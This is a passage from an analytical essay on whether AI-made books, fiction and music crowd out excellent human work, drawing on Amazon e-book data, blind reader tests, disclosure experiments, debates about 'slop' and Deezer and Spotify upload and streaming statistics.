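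Volume can achieve little on its own, because repeating the same weak process gives similar results each time. The January version found 36 newcomers who had released at least 50 books each in the eight subcategories since first appearing there in 2024 or 2025. One of them had 456 titles, which had received 37 ratings in total.

### Who uses AI, and whether the gap is closing

Part of the gap between AI and non-AI books comes from differences in who uses AI. In the eight subcategories, more than 40% of the books by authors who started after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% of the books by returning authors. Among returning authors, those whose earlier books had done well used AI least.

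Reimers and Waldfogel separated the effect of AI from that of the author by comparing books by the same person. In 2025, AI books in these subcategories received 78% fewer ratings on average than non-AI books, but only 29% fewer than the same author's other books. Most of the gap therefore comes from differences between the authors who use AI and those who don't. Even the 29% figure may overstate the harm from AI, because authors might use AI mainly for the books they care least about.

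The overall gap has narrowed, with AI books expected to receive 89% fewer ratings than other books in 2023 and 78% fewer in 2025. In the main sample, none of the most widely used books of 2023 contained AI text, but by 2025 AI books had begun to appear in the higher-use groups. This is the best sign in the data that AI-made work might eventually reach the top.

Reimers and Waldfogel think better technology explains part of the change, because the gap between books by the same author also narrowed. The evidence for this is weak. That gap fell from 35% in 2023 to 29% in 2025, a small change given how uncertain both estimates are. After they accounted for how many AI books each author had already released, it fell only from 35% to 33%. Most of the overall narrowing therefore probably came from a change in who was using AI. The books in the study also came out before the end of 2025, so they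 can't show what authors can do with the stronger models of 2026.

### Addition or replacement

If AI books had replaced human ones, the number of non-AI books would have fallen. The table estimates that number for each year by multiplying the releases in the May version by the share in which the detector found no AI text. It counts all 2022 books as human.

| Year | All new e-books | Share with AI text | Books without AI text |
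|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29 million | about 0% | 1.29 million |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 1.35 million |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 1.22 million |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 1.45 million |

The number of books without AI text has not fallen, and Reimers and Waldfogel found that use of these books has also stayed about the same. So far, AI books have added to human ones rather than replaced them. These figures show no sign of the loss of human attempts that would lower the quality of the best work.

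Authors who were active before 2023 began releasing more books in 2024. According to the newest version, their output of non-AI books stayed stable, so the increase must have come from books with AI text. Benzell and Fradkin discuss the possibility that authors were already working on some of these books and that AI only sped up their release. If so, part of the increase would be temporary.

A count of titles can't show whether authors are putting less effort into each book now that revenue per book has fallen. It also includes any AI-written books that the detector missed, and these would hide a fall in the number of books written by people.

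### Why the estimated benefit shrank

Reimers and Waldfogel also estimated how much consumer surplus the new books created. Their figures fell considerably during 2026.

| Source | Comparison | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| January version | Books from 2023–25 against books from 2020–22 | +21% with actual releases, +53% if releases tripled |
| NBER summary, 1 May | Same | About +5% with actual releases, about +10% if releases tripled |
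| May version | Each year's books with and without those containing AI | +0.4% in 2023, +3.3% in 2024, +7.2% in 2025 |
| Newest version | Effect of AI books | "Only modestly" higher |

The January version summed up its results as a gain of "a quarter to a half" once the market had settled. It compared a market with only books from the earlier period to one with only books from the later period. If both periods had produced the same number of books, the later period's lower average quality would have reduced surplus by 13%. The rise from 3.6 million to 6.7 million releases turned this loss into a gain.

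NBER's summary gives the same release counts and the same 13% loss, but a gain of 5% instead of 21%, and it doesn't explain the difference. The difference may come from the projection of future ratings, since many of the later books were only months old. An estimate that can fall this much without any change in the number of books deserves little confidence.

The comparison between periods also could not separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed after 2022, and Benzell and Fradkin objected to the January version for this reason. Readers' interest in a category can rise for many reasons, Amazon changes its recommendations, and online shops keep changing how they ask customers for ratings. They also wanted someone to run an AI detector on the successful books before crediting AI with their success.

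The May version dealt with much of this objection. It took all the books from a single year and calculated how much surplus readers would lose if those with AI text disappeared. For 2025, the loss was 7.2%. This estimate is more relevant than the January figures, which measured something different.

The size of the gain follows from how little people read the AI books. In the researchers' model, surplus is proportional to

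ln(1 + *D*^(1 − σ)),

where *D* adds up the appeal of all the available books, and σ describes how readily readers swap one new book for another. It runs from 0 to 1, and the researchers set it at 0.443. Each book's share of *D* equals its share of use. Since new books take up only a small part of the market that the researchers assume, surplus grows almost in proportion to *D* raised to the power 0.557. A gain of 7.2% then means that AI books raised *D* by about 13%, because 1.13 to the power 0.557 is about 1.07. So they made up over half of the new books in 2025 but attracted only about 12% of the use. If people had read them as much as the other books, the gain would have been about 50%.

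The gain for 2025 falls to 3.2% if readers see books as closer substitutes (σ = 0.75) and rises to 9.8% if they see them as more distinct (σ = 0.25).

The model also rules out some kinds of harm by assumption. Every additional book increases *D*, however slightly, so even a worthless one can never make readers worse off. Real readers may waste time on bad books or miss good ones. Conversable Economist's *How Is AI Affecting the Quantity and Quality of New Books* (2026) therefore concludes that more choice among middling books is a modest gain if people can easily ignore the poor ones. The model also takes the non-AI books as given, so if competition from AI had discouraged someone from writing a good novel, the calculation would omit that loss.

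### What ratings can show about excellence

The number of ratings is a reasonable measure of how many people read a book, but a much weaker measure of its excellence. Reimers and Waldfogel define quality as whatever induces people to buy, which includes a striking cover and a low price. The Music Lab experiments showed that early luck can also greatly affect popularity. A novel that few people read but that changes how other novelists write would count as a failure by this measure.

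The top group is also very large. The 200 most-used books in each of 30 categories each month add up to as many as 72,000 a year. An average over so many books would barely change if AI had helped produce ten masterpieces or prevented ten. The finding that the top did not change is therefore strong evidence about commercially successful books, but little evidence about the handful that later writers might study.

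Reading time is also limited. If people read the same number of books each year, twice as many excellent novels may only divide the same readers among more titles, and the best books would receive no more ratings than before. The flat number of ratings for top books is therefore somewhat weaker evidence against the rival view than it first appears.

Reimers and Waldfogel distinguish commercial success from cultural importance, though they think the lack of any effect at the top suggests a limit to what AI can do for elite work. In the article that FlowingData quotes, they said they cared less about literary quality than about revenue and market growth.

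Waldfogel's *Copyright Protection, Technological Change, and the Quality of New Products* uses a measure closer to excellence for recorded music, an index built from critics' retrospective lists of the best work. These lists can include albums that sold poorly at first. The same method could show whether more or fewer outstanding books were published during the surge in AI-made books, but critics will need several more years before they can look back on 2025.

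## Is AI-made work mediocre, and does its origin matter?

Researchers can test a work's quality without waiting for critics to look back on it, by hiding who or what made it and asking people to judge it. But people who call AI-made work mediocre may mean that its craft is average, that it is unoriginal, or that nobody put effort or intent into it.

A work can deserve one of these complaints without deserving the others. A good forgery of a Vermeer is excellently crafted but unoriginal, while a clumsy first novel may be original and have taken ten years to write. People in the Deezer and Ipsos poll who expected low-quality, generic-sounding music were complaining about both craft and originality. An exemplar needs some of both, since later makers learn little from a copy that they couldn't learn from the original. Whether it also needs a human author depends partly on what audiences value.

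### Trained writers against AI models

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) compared how well AI models and 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programmes, could imitate 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Ernest Hemingway. Each writer received 20 samples of an author's work, a description of the style and a summary of a passage from one of the author's books. The writer then turned the summary into 200 to 450 words in that style, for $75 and with no deadline. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 human excerpts.

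The researchers gave the same instructions to three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). For each of 30 living authors, they also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o, training it further on that author's complete works. They cut the books into passages, had GPT-4o summarise each one, and trained the model to turn the summaries back into the author's own words. They left out the passage the model would later have to write.

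Judges then compared a human excerpt and an AI excerpt with the same content. They were not told that AI had written either one. The writers were the expert judges, but never judged their own work, and 131 college-educated people were the lay judges. Three experts and five lay judges assessed each pair. The table shows how often the majority chose the AI excerpt.

| | Experts | Lay judges |
|---|---|---|
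| Better writing, prompted models | 17.3% | 56.0% |
| Better writing, fine-tuned model | 62.2% | 68.9% |
| Closer to the author's style, prompted models | 28.0% | 47.3% |
| Closer to the author's style, fine-tuned model | 81.1% | 80.0% |

With ordinary prompting, the experts preferred the human writing in about five out of six pairs. After the AI was fine-tuned, they preferred its writing in 56 of 90 pairs (62%). That is a large change, but the AI's lead is modest, and with only 90 pairs the true rate could plausibly be from 52% to 72%.

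The lay judges gave different reasons from the experts. They praised writing that flowed and was easy to follow, and one complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for them. The experts wrote more about the narrator's voice, the imagery and what small details revealed about a character. The experts also agreed with one another much more. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement, their agreement on writing quality ranged from 0.41 to 0.67, while the lay judges' agreement never exceeded 0.22 on either question. Because the lay judges hardly agreed, their majority preference is weak evidence that a passage is good. The experts' verdict also matters more to the crowding-out argument, because writers tend to learn from work that other writers admire.

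A companion paper, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), counted individual choices instead of majority votes and added a larger group of 516 general readers. Experts chose the fine-tuned model's writing about 58% of the time, and general readers 70%. Pangram's detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-written, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning works by removing habits such as clichés, but their analysis supports this only in part. Such habits accounted for about 16% of the link between how detectable a prompted passage was and how little the experts liked it.

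So AI writing can be better than average in craft, at least in short passages, though it was only average when the models were used the way most people use them. Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81, so money is not much of an obstacle to doing better.

The human writers in this contest were imitating someone else, though. The researchers could not use the famous authors' own passages, because judges might have recognised them or looked them up. The experiment therefore shows that a fine-tuned model often imitates Marilynne Robinson better than a gifted younger writer does, not that it writes better than Robinson. The method also needs a distinguished body of work to start from, and the experiment gives no evidence that it can produce a new style as well as more work in an existing one.

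### Other blind tests of stories and songs

In their preprint *Bot or not*, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University had 1,498 adults each read a whole story by either a human or ChatGPT. Those who read the ChatGPT story rated it as better and more absorbing than the others rated the human story. Another 905 adults read both and did no better than chance at identifying the AI one. People who said they knew a lot about AI guessed somewhat better, while those who said they knew a lot about fiction did not.

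Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI* (2026) reports that the published version had 1,682 participants and six stories, and again found that readers preferred the AI stories. The gap was small, at 6% for quality and 8% for engagement according to Sarcone's *When AI Writes What We Want to Read*. Three of the stories were by human authors and the other three were AI versions based on them, according to the Beijing newspaper 新京报's *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026). The AI therefore took its material from the human stories. With only three originals, the result may also depend heavily on which ones the researchers picked.

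The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence asked blog readers to rate eight stories of about 350 words and guess which were by AI. The human stories were by Lawrence and three other novelists, including Robin Hobb. The four have sold around 15 million books between them. Readers could not reliably tell the difference and preferred the AI stories, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*. But novelists who are used to writing hundreds of pages may not be at their best in 350 words.

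AI had less of an advantage in a larger sample of stories. Appel, Malecki and colleagues wrote 100 prompts and gave each one to a student and to ChatGPT. Their 380 readers found the AI stories as entertaining as the students' stories but less absorbing. The students were not professional writers. Unlike in Sears and Weisberg's experiment, ChatGPT had no existing story to rework. The different results could mean that AI does better when a human has already supplied a good plot, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

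*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 308 listeners could tell AI songs from human ones. Listeners heard pairs of songs, one made with the AI music service Suno and one by an independent artist. Suno's users had chosen to share the AI songs online, so these songs resemble what people actually release. When listeners named one song as the AI one, they were right 53% of the time for randomly matched pairs, which is no better than guessing. They were right 66% of the time when the two songs sounded alike, perhaps because odd vocals are easier to notice when the style is the same. People who had played an instrument for more than five years did better.

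Sounding enough like a human song to confuse listeners is a low standard of quality. The human songs in this test came from a free online collection, not from the charts or critics' lists. If a listener can't tell an AI song from an average song by an unknown band, that shows only that the AI song is about average.

### From a good passage to a good novel

Most of this research uses short tests because long ones are expensive. The journalist Ben Mauk asks in *a simple question about ai and art* why nearly all attempts to prove AI's literary ability use short excerpts that imitate known writers. Chakrabarty and Dhillon chose excerpts because any longer work must sustain its style and voice, and because the models of the time could not maintain plot, theme and quality over thousands of words.

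Readers don't judge a novel by counting the passages they prefer. If they did, and preferred the AI version of each 450-word passage 58% of the time, independently of the others, they would choose a 90,000-word AI novel, which has 200 such passages, about 99% of the time. Over a whole novel, a phrase that is charming once becomes irritating by its tenth appearance, and a scene on page 300 depends on what the reader learned on page 20. *Fabula* (2026) lists repetition, a lack of subtext and predictable, moralising endings among the weaknesses of earlier AI fiction, and a reader can't notice a bad ending in an excerpt that leaves it out.

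Lawrence (2025), a novelist, guessed that the human authors would beat the models of 2025 every time if the stories were novellas of 20,000 words, but could not persuade busy novelists to write them or enough readers to read them.

The short tests are even less informative about originality, because many of them supply the idea. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's models worked from summaries of published passages, and Sears and Weisberg's AI stories reworked human ones. For a quiz in March 2026, the New York Times asked an AI model to choose a strong piece of existing writing and write its own version, and readers picked the one they preferred. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) pointed out that the AI had therefore chosen the passages it was compared with, and that some of them were not especially good. The journalist Max Read, in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, called the quiz deeply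 defective but accepted that most people probably can't identify well-prompted AI writing and may well prefer it. A test of originality would have to let both the AI and the human writers choose what to write about, and ask judges who know the field whether they had seen anything like it before.

The models in these experiments are also old. Models from 2026 seem to write more coherent long texts, but the evidence comes mostly from automated measures and individual readers. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) presents a model built to write books, which beat GPT-5.5 on all seven of the paper's measures of narrative technique. Claude Opus 4.8 beat the specialised model on three of them, including whether a character's goal stays active and whether the viewpoint stays controlled. These measures are narrow, and a novel could do well on all seven and still be dull. The researchers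 chose them because they think AI judges cannot reliably distinguish good writing from bad.

A reader commenting on the essay *LLMs and Literature* had argued that a clever prompt keeps a model's writing interesting for only a few times the prompt's length before its originality runs out. The reader then asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a fantasy romance and got 9,500 words that were fun to read and better than most amateur fan fiction. But several metaphors made no sense, and the love interest was a scholar with ink-stained fingers, a detail the reader had already seen in many models' answers to similar requests.

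AI models can still recognise one another's prose. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) finds that leading models, given a single text and no special tools, identify AI writing about as well as specialised detectors. Claude Fable 5.2 can often name the company whose model wrote it. The explanations mention stylistic habits, such as Gemini's clichés and invented quotations. The same models can also recognise many human authors, so a recognisable style isn't necessarily bad. But if a company's model has the same habits for every user, its thousandth novel will seem less original than its first.

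For premise 2, this evidence supports a narrower claim than critics of AI often make. When people use a model in the ordinary way, experts find the writing clearly worse than a trained writer's, and much AI-made writing is probably produced this way. AI-written books on Amazon also get lower ratings on average. With more work, people can get AI to match trained writers in passages about a page long. None of these experiments shows that AI has written an exemplar, but their designs would not have revealed one.

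### What people do when they learn the origin

Even if AI matched the best human writers, audiences might treat its work differently. In *Bot or not*, Sears and Weisberg told half the readers that a human had written their story and the other half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who actually wrote it. Readers gave higher ratings when they believed the author was human, even though they preferred the stories the AI had written.

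This penalty is hard to remove. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes sixteen experiments with 27,491 participants. In the first five, people read poems and stories by ChatGPT, but some readers were told that a human wrote them. The researchers varied the form, point of view and emotional tone, and replaced the human characters with aliens, animals and robots. Each time, readers rated the work lower when they thought it was by AI.

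People can rate a story without giving anything up, so the money and time they spend on it are a better guide to how much they care. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) had 654 people assess part of a short story labelled as written by a human or by AI, then asked how much money or work they would give to read the rest. *Preferences for Human vs. AI-Generated Stories*, a summary of what appears to be the same experiment, reports that readers judged the story more harshly when they thought AI had written it but spent just as much money and time on it. Someone who wants to know how a story ends may pay for the ending whoever wrote it, but might still refuse to buy a whole book written by AI.

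The results for music were different. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement ran two experiments in 2024. In one, people rated electronic dance music no lower when they knew AI had made it. In the other, the researchers played pop and dance songs, some made by people and some by AI, and told only some listeners which were which. Listeners liked the AI songs better overall, but they were less keen to hear a song again and less willing to pay for it when they knew it was by AI. Pop listeners accounted for most of the drop.

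Publishers also act as if origin matters. Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) reports that authors have lost book deals or had their books withdrawn after being accused of using AI. These publishers may be reacting to a suspected lie or to bad publicity as much as to the quality of the book.

### Prejudice or part of the value?

One reading of these experiments is that readers are prejudiced against AI writing. The words are the same whatever the label, so a reader who enjoys a paragraph and then calls it badly written after learning that AI wrote it has made a mistake. *LLMs and Literature* defends a version of this view. It argues that writing is good if it makes people think or feel, and compares AI text to a sunset, which can move people even though nobody intended anything by it.

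The other reading is that authorship is part of what people value. Suppose a friend sends you a moving apology, and you discover AI wrote it. The sentences are as good as before, but you have lost your reason to think your friend is sorry. It would be strange to call your disappointment a prejudice. Similarly, memoirs and love songs matter more if somebody lived through what they describe.

Beliefs about the author can also change how people read. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which people read identical metaphors attributed either to a famous poet or to a computer program. When they thought the poet had written them, they found the metaphors more meaningful, understood them faster and came up with richer interpretations. Readers will work at a difficult line if they trust that somebody meant something by it. The sunset comparison doesn't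 account for this, since people admire a sunset without trying to work out what it means.

If people are prejudiced against AI, disclosure should lower their opinion of a work's craft, which an author's identity can't change. If they value authorship, disclosure should mainly affect how authentic or meaningful the work seems and whether they want to return to it. PsyPost reports lower ratings for quality itself, which looks like prejudice. The University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026) reports that people found identical text less authentic when they thought AI had helped to write it, which may be an accurate judgement. The music results also fit the authorship explanation, if pop fans care more than dance fans about the person singing.

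Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the trained writers in their study, who struggled with the same question when shown cases where they had preferred AI writing. One was "pretty horrified". Another worried about having chosen readable passages over stranger, more original ones. Several decided that the value of writing lay in the process and the intention behind it, not in the finished prose. They may have been saving face, but this may also have been the first time they had needed to separate the two.

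How long human makers can count on an advantage depends partly on whether audiences are prejudiced against AI-made work or prefer human authors. Prejudice may fade as people get used to AI-made work, as it did with photography and synthesisers, but a preference for human authors could last much longer. That preference protects human makers only where audiences know who made the work. Listeners can judge an unlabelled AI song only by its sound, and on sound alone it would have beaten the human-made songs in Friedrichsen and colleagues' experiment.

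### Why authorship matters most in fine art

Collectors of fine art pay for authorship more openly than any other audience. In 2005, two dealers bought a damaged painting of Christ for less than $10,000, when people thought it was a copy of a lost painting by Leonardo da Vinci. After restoration, several experts attributed it to Leonardo, and in 2017 it sold at Christie's as *Salvator Mundi* for $450 million. Restoration improved the picture, but almost all of the increase in price came from the attribution to Leonardo.

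AI art entered this market early. In 2018, Christie's sold *Portrait of Edmond de Belamy*, a blurred face that the French group Obvious had made with AI, for $432,500, after estimating it at no more than $10,000. In November 2024, Sotheby's sold a portrait of the computer scientist Alan Turing by the humanoid robot Ai-Da for about $1.08 million. Christie's held its first sale devoted to AI art, *Augmented Intelligence*, in February and March 2025. Thousands of artists signed an open letter asking the auction house to cancel it, because many AI models had been trained on artists' work without permission. The sale went ahead and raised $728,784.

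This was more than Christie's had predicted but tiny compared with the whole art market. In their annual report, Art Basel and UBS estimated worldwide art sales in 2024 at $57.5 billion. The Christie's sale amounted to about $13 for every million dollars of that. Seven years earlier, when AI images were still a novelty, the Belamy portrait alone had raised more than half as much as this sale.

The buyers were paying for work by artists who had used AI as part of long, recognisable careers, not for images that anyone could generate. The most expensive work, at $277,200, was by Refik Anadol, who has an international reputation. The sale also included work by Harold Cohen, who began writing drawing programs in the late 1960s. Collectors seem willing to accept a machine's involvement as long as the work is credited to a known person or a famous robot.

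Fine art is an extreme case because a painting's price also reflects its scarcity, and some buyers hope to sell it for more later. Nobody streams a song as an investment. The auctions show that authorship can support high prices even when free images are plentiful, but only a few artists benefit. An illustrator who draws pictures for a company's website usually isn't famous, and the company may not care who drew them.

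### Can slop be worth having?

Kommers and colleagues argue in *Why Slop Matters* that AI-made work can be worth having even when it isn't good. They think slop keeps spreading despite its apparent lack of value because it meets a demand for niche work that was going unmet. Economists use the term "optimum product diversity" for the right balance between the benefit of more variety and its cost.

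Suppose 40 people would each pay $3 for a cartoon about their village football club. An animator who charges $2,000 won't make it. If AI can make a worse version for $5, and each of the 40 values it at $1, they are still $35 better off as a group. Kommers and colleagues give the example of a child who would enjoy a video of their father dancing.

Nishal, Sax and Kieslich (2026), in *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That*, reply that this example doesn't fit the definition of slop it is meant to defend. Kommers and colleagues describe slop as mass-producible and lacking in communicative intent, but the child's video has an audience of one and is clearly meant to make fun of Dad. The objection is partly right. Kommers and colleagues allow that slop can be personal as long as the method suits mass production. But a defence of private jokes doesn't extend to accounts that post a thousand videos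 to catch strangers' attention, which are the subject of most complaints about slop.

Nishal and colleagues also doubt that the demand is genuine. Social media companies design their feeds to keep people watching, so they may have created the appetite for endless content, and satisfying it would then be no great service. But advertising and habit shape nearly all demand for culture, including demand for good novels. A better test would be whether people are glad afterwards that they watched. That would distinguish the football cartoon from a video that somebody watched only because it came next.

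The other half of the economic argument is that AI-made work costs little, and the reply to this half is stronger. Kommers and colleagues count the cost to the person typing the prompt. Nishal and colleagues add the harms to everyone else, such as electricity use, the growing power of a few technology companies and the use of floods of content to influence elections. They also point out that nobody asked the father whether he wanted to appear in the video. In the football example, a gain of $35 would disappear if a hundred people came across the cartoon by accident and each wasted a few minutes on it.

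The remaining argument is that critics were wrong about kitsch such as Tin Pan Alley songs, so they may be wrong about slop. Kommers and colleagues add that people can use even inferior material to express who they are, for example with a realistic picture of themselves walking on the moon. Nishal and colleagues answer that critics have also despised many things, including spam and clickbait, that nobody has come to value since. Defenders of slop therefore have to show that it is more like Tin Pan Alley songs than like spam.

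They doubt that it does. Kitsch borrowed the standards of high art and tried to live up to them, it circulated among people who could discuss it, and audiences returned to it for decades. Fan fiction has similarly gained respect through communities whose members share conventions and give each other feedback. A video generated for one viewer has no such community, but some AI-made work does. Many strangers have seen and joked about the same absurd AI images, so the lack of a shared audience is a problem for personalised slop more than for slop in general.

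The history of kitsch is also less reassuring than it seems. Tin Pan Alley's publishers issued songs by the thousand, and the Great American Songbook contains only the small part that singers kept performing. Later generations picked out the good songs rather than deciding that cheap songs in general were good, and they had help from performers who knew the repertoire and had reasons to search it.

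## Can listeners and editors still find excellent work?

The third premise of the crowding-out argument is that a flood of AI-made work makes excellent work harder to find. Deezer now receives 90,000 AI-generated tracks each day, far more than the singers who searched Tin Pan Alley's songs ever faced. Music streaming is a good place to test the premise, because the services count plays and Deezer tries to detect every AI track.

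### How extra work can hide good work

Congestion occurs when so many works are available that good ones become harder to find. Suppose a service receives 90,000 human-made songs a day, and a listener would love one in every hundred. If she tries songs at random for half a minute each, she needs 100 attempts, or 50 minutes, on average to find one she loves. Now suppose AI adds another 90,000 songs a day, of which she would love one in a thousand. She would now love 990 songs instead of 900, but out of 180,000, so finding one takes about 182 attempts, or 91 minutes, on average. If a new favourite is worth an hour of searching to her, she would have searched before the AI songs were added, but not after.

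The people who upload the extra songs don't compensate her for the time she loses, so Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, treat congestion as a form of pollution. Congestion depends on quality as well as volume. If she loved one in a hundred of the AI songs too, her search would take no longer than before. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, model congestion as depending on both the cost and the quality of AI-made work.

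Few listeners search at random, because recommender systems choose songs for them. But a service has to play a new song to some listeners to find out whether others will like it. If a service can spare 10 million trial plays a day, each song gets 100 plays when there are 100,000 new songs, but only 50 when there are 200,000. With 100 plays each, a song that 5% of listeners would save comes out ahead of one that 10% would save about 9% of the time. With 50 plays each, this happens about 17% of the time. More songs therefore mean more mistakes, unless the service can screen out weak songs before the trial.

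Another mechanism is adverse selection, which is part of Cao's model. The economist George Akerlof described it in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using the example of used cars. Suppose buyers value a good car at $10,000 and a bad one (a "lemon") at $4,000, while owners will sell a good car for $8,000 and a bad one for $3,000. If half the cars are good but buyers can't tell which, they will pay the average value, $7,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, even though a sale between $8,000 and $10,000 would leave both sides better off. Only lemons remain on the market, so buyers will then pay just $4,000.

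A streaming subscriber pays the same monthly fee whatever she plays, so the price of a song can't fall in this way. But listening also takes attention. If unknown artists disappoint her more often, she may skip their songs sooner or stop trying them, and excellent newcomers would then lose listeners along with the spammers. The comparison with cars is imperfect because a car's owner knows its faults, while a musician often can't tell whether a song is any good, though he does know whether it took a year or a minute to make.

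Congestion can occur even if people recognise a good song within seconds, because they still have to find it among all the others. A lemons problem arises only if they can't judge a song before listening to much of it. Filters help with congestion, but solving a lemons problem requires something buyers can trust, such as a guarantee or a brand name.

### Deezer's flood

AI-generated songs made up about 10% of Deezer's daily uploads in January 2025 and 18% that April, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). The later figures below are from Time's *AI Slop Is Threatening Musicians* (2026), Mixmag's *Almost half of all music uploaded to Deezer daily is AI-generated* and Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). The last column shows the number of non-AI tracks, calculated from the number of AI tracks and their share of uploads.

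| Month | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | about 10,000 | about 10% | about 90,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | about 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | about 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | about 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | about 90,000 or more |

AI may have made slightly under half of the music uploaded to Deezer in June. Deezer announced the June figure on 21 July, and The Next Web reported that AI had made more than half of the month's uploads. In its notes, Deezer claims this only for peak days.

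The number of tracks not made by AI has barely changed. Ingham (2026), in *The AI Music Streaming Flood*, concludes that AI music has added to human music, as happened with e-books, instead of displacing it. Streaming was already so crowded that unknown musicians were hard to find. Ingham reports that of the 253 million tracks on streaming services at the end of 2025, 55.3 million had received no plays that year and 88% fewer than 1,000.

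AI supplies about half of Deezer's new tracks but accounts for only 1–3% of streams, and many of those streams come from bots that fraudsters use to collect royalties on songs they upload. Deezer judged up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 to be fraudulent, compared with 8% of all streams. If the 85% figure still holds, people's listening to AI music accounts for 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

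In *A Modest Proposal*, a musician writing as dadadrummer objects that even Deezer's "small fraction" is already as large as Taylor Swift's audience. The musician also cites a forecast, commissioned by the authors' rights body CISAC, that AI music will take about 20% of streaming revenue by 2028. The comparison with Swift exaggerates the problem for premise 3, because streams by bots don't take up anyone's attention. The forecast would require AI's share to grow at least sixfold in about two years.

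The low share of streams reflects Deezer's policy as well as listeners' choices, however. Deezer keeps every track it detects as AI-made out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, and gives this as the reason for the low figure. The data show that a service can keep a large number of AI uploads from attracting much listening, but not how much they would attract without such restrictions.

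### AI music in people's libraries

In November 2026 Wendel reported that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who had joined Deezer from other services in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the accompanying Ipsos survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. The two figures come from different groups, but if the groups were alike, at least 31% of users would have AI music in their playlists without knowing it.

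The 57% figure could reflect very little AI music. If AI tracks are spread evenly, a library of 500 songs has a 57% chance of containing at least one when only about 0.17% of songs are AI-made, an average of less than one per library. The average would be higher if AI tracks cluster in some people's libraries. The finding is better evidence that people don't notice AI music than that they listen to much of it.

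Deezer also reports that 97% of people failed a 2025 blind test with two AI songs and one human song. If they had to label each song, random guessing would have got all three right 12.5% of the time, so a 3% success rate is worse than chance. The particular songs may have misled people, or many may have answered that they didn't know. The listeners in Figueiredo and colleagues' experiment did at least as well as chance.

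More people want AI music to be labeled than want to filter it out. In the 2026 survey, 80% of respondents wanted labels on both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music. Only 41% of streaming users said they would filter out fully AI-generated music, and 61% said they would listen to it at least once out of curiosity.

Deezer has a commercial interest in these results. It has sold its detector to other companies since January 2026, and the detector becomes more valuable if AI-made uploads increase and listeners can't recognise them. Its upload figures therefore need checking against another service's.

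### What happened on Spotify

In *An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming*, Wu, Passananti and colleagues (2026) started with a list of 256 million Spotify tracks published by the pirate library Anna's Archive, which supposedly covered 99% of Spotify's catalogue. Removing duplicates left about 185 million, of which 53 million had come out since January 2024. The researchers looked up each recording on Deezer and used Deezer's AI label instead of running a detector on the songs themselves. This worked for 40.7 million of the newer tracks. Most of the rest came from countries where Deezer doesn't operate.

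AI's share of weekly releases rose from under 1% in January 2024 to over 40% in early November 2025. This shows that the surge in AI-made music reached the largest streaming service too, but it doesn't independently confirm Deezer's detector, since the labels came from Deezer.

Wu and colleagues also tested an open version of the detection method, which correctly classified 99.6% of 2,000 songs, half of them human-made and half made with the AI services Suno and Udio. But when the researchers altered 20 AI songs, for example by compressing the files or shifting the pitch, and released them on Deezer, the service labelled none of them as AI. Evading the detector therefore takes little effort. Deezer told the researchers that it had found little sign of people trying, so the counts are probably about right for now, but they may miss more AI music as AI labels begin to cost its makers money.

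About 371,000 artists had released at least one AI track, and 266,000 had released only AI tracks. AI artists released an average of five tracks a month, compared with one for human artists. One AI artist had released more than 60,000 tracks. The most varied 1% of AI artists had each covered more than 12 genres. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the uploaders are hoping for a lucky hit, since few musicians could do good work in so many styles.

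The researchers classed anyone releasing at least 30 AI tracks a month as a slop artist. This group made up only 2.7% of AI artists but was producing most of the AI tracks by October 2025. The cut-off measures quantity, not quality, so it could include a prolific maker of good music and miss someone who releases ten bad songs a month.

Listeners mostly ignored the AI tracks. From January to May 2026, 92.7% of them got fewer than 1,000 plays, compared with 67.5% of human tracks. Human tracks were about ten times as likely to pass 100,000 plays, and 100 times as likely to pass ten million. Listeners also showed less loyalty to AI artists. After a human artist's first big hit, a typical song's daily plays rose to 16 times their earlier level, compared with only five times for AI artists.

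This is stronger evidence than Deezer's share of streams, because Spotify did not yet generally exclude AI artists from its recommendations. It did remove tracks it considered spam, and the study can't include those.

Spotify's recommendations also kept most AI music away from people who weren't already playing it. Wu and colleagues mapped 3.5 billion links between songs and the songs Spotify recommends after them. AI tracks made up 1.2% of the 33 million songs mapped. Of the human songs, 84% had no link to any AI track, while 93% of the AI songs linked to other AI songs. A listener who starts with human music will therefore usually stay with it. This is evidence against severe congestion for people who let Spotify choose, though 16% of human songs linked to at least one AI track.

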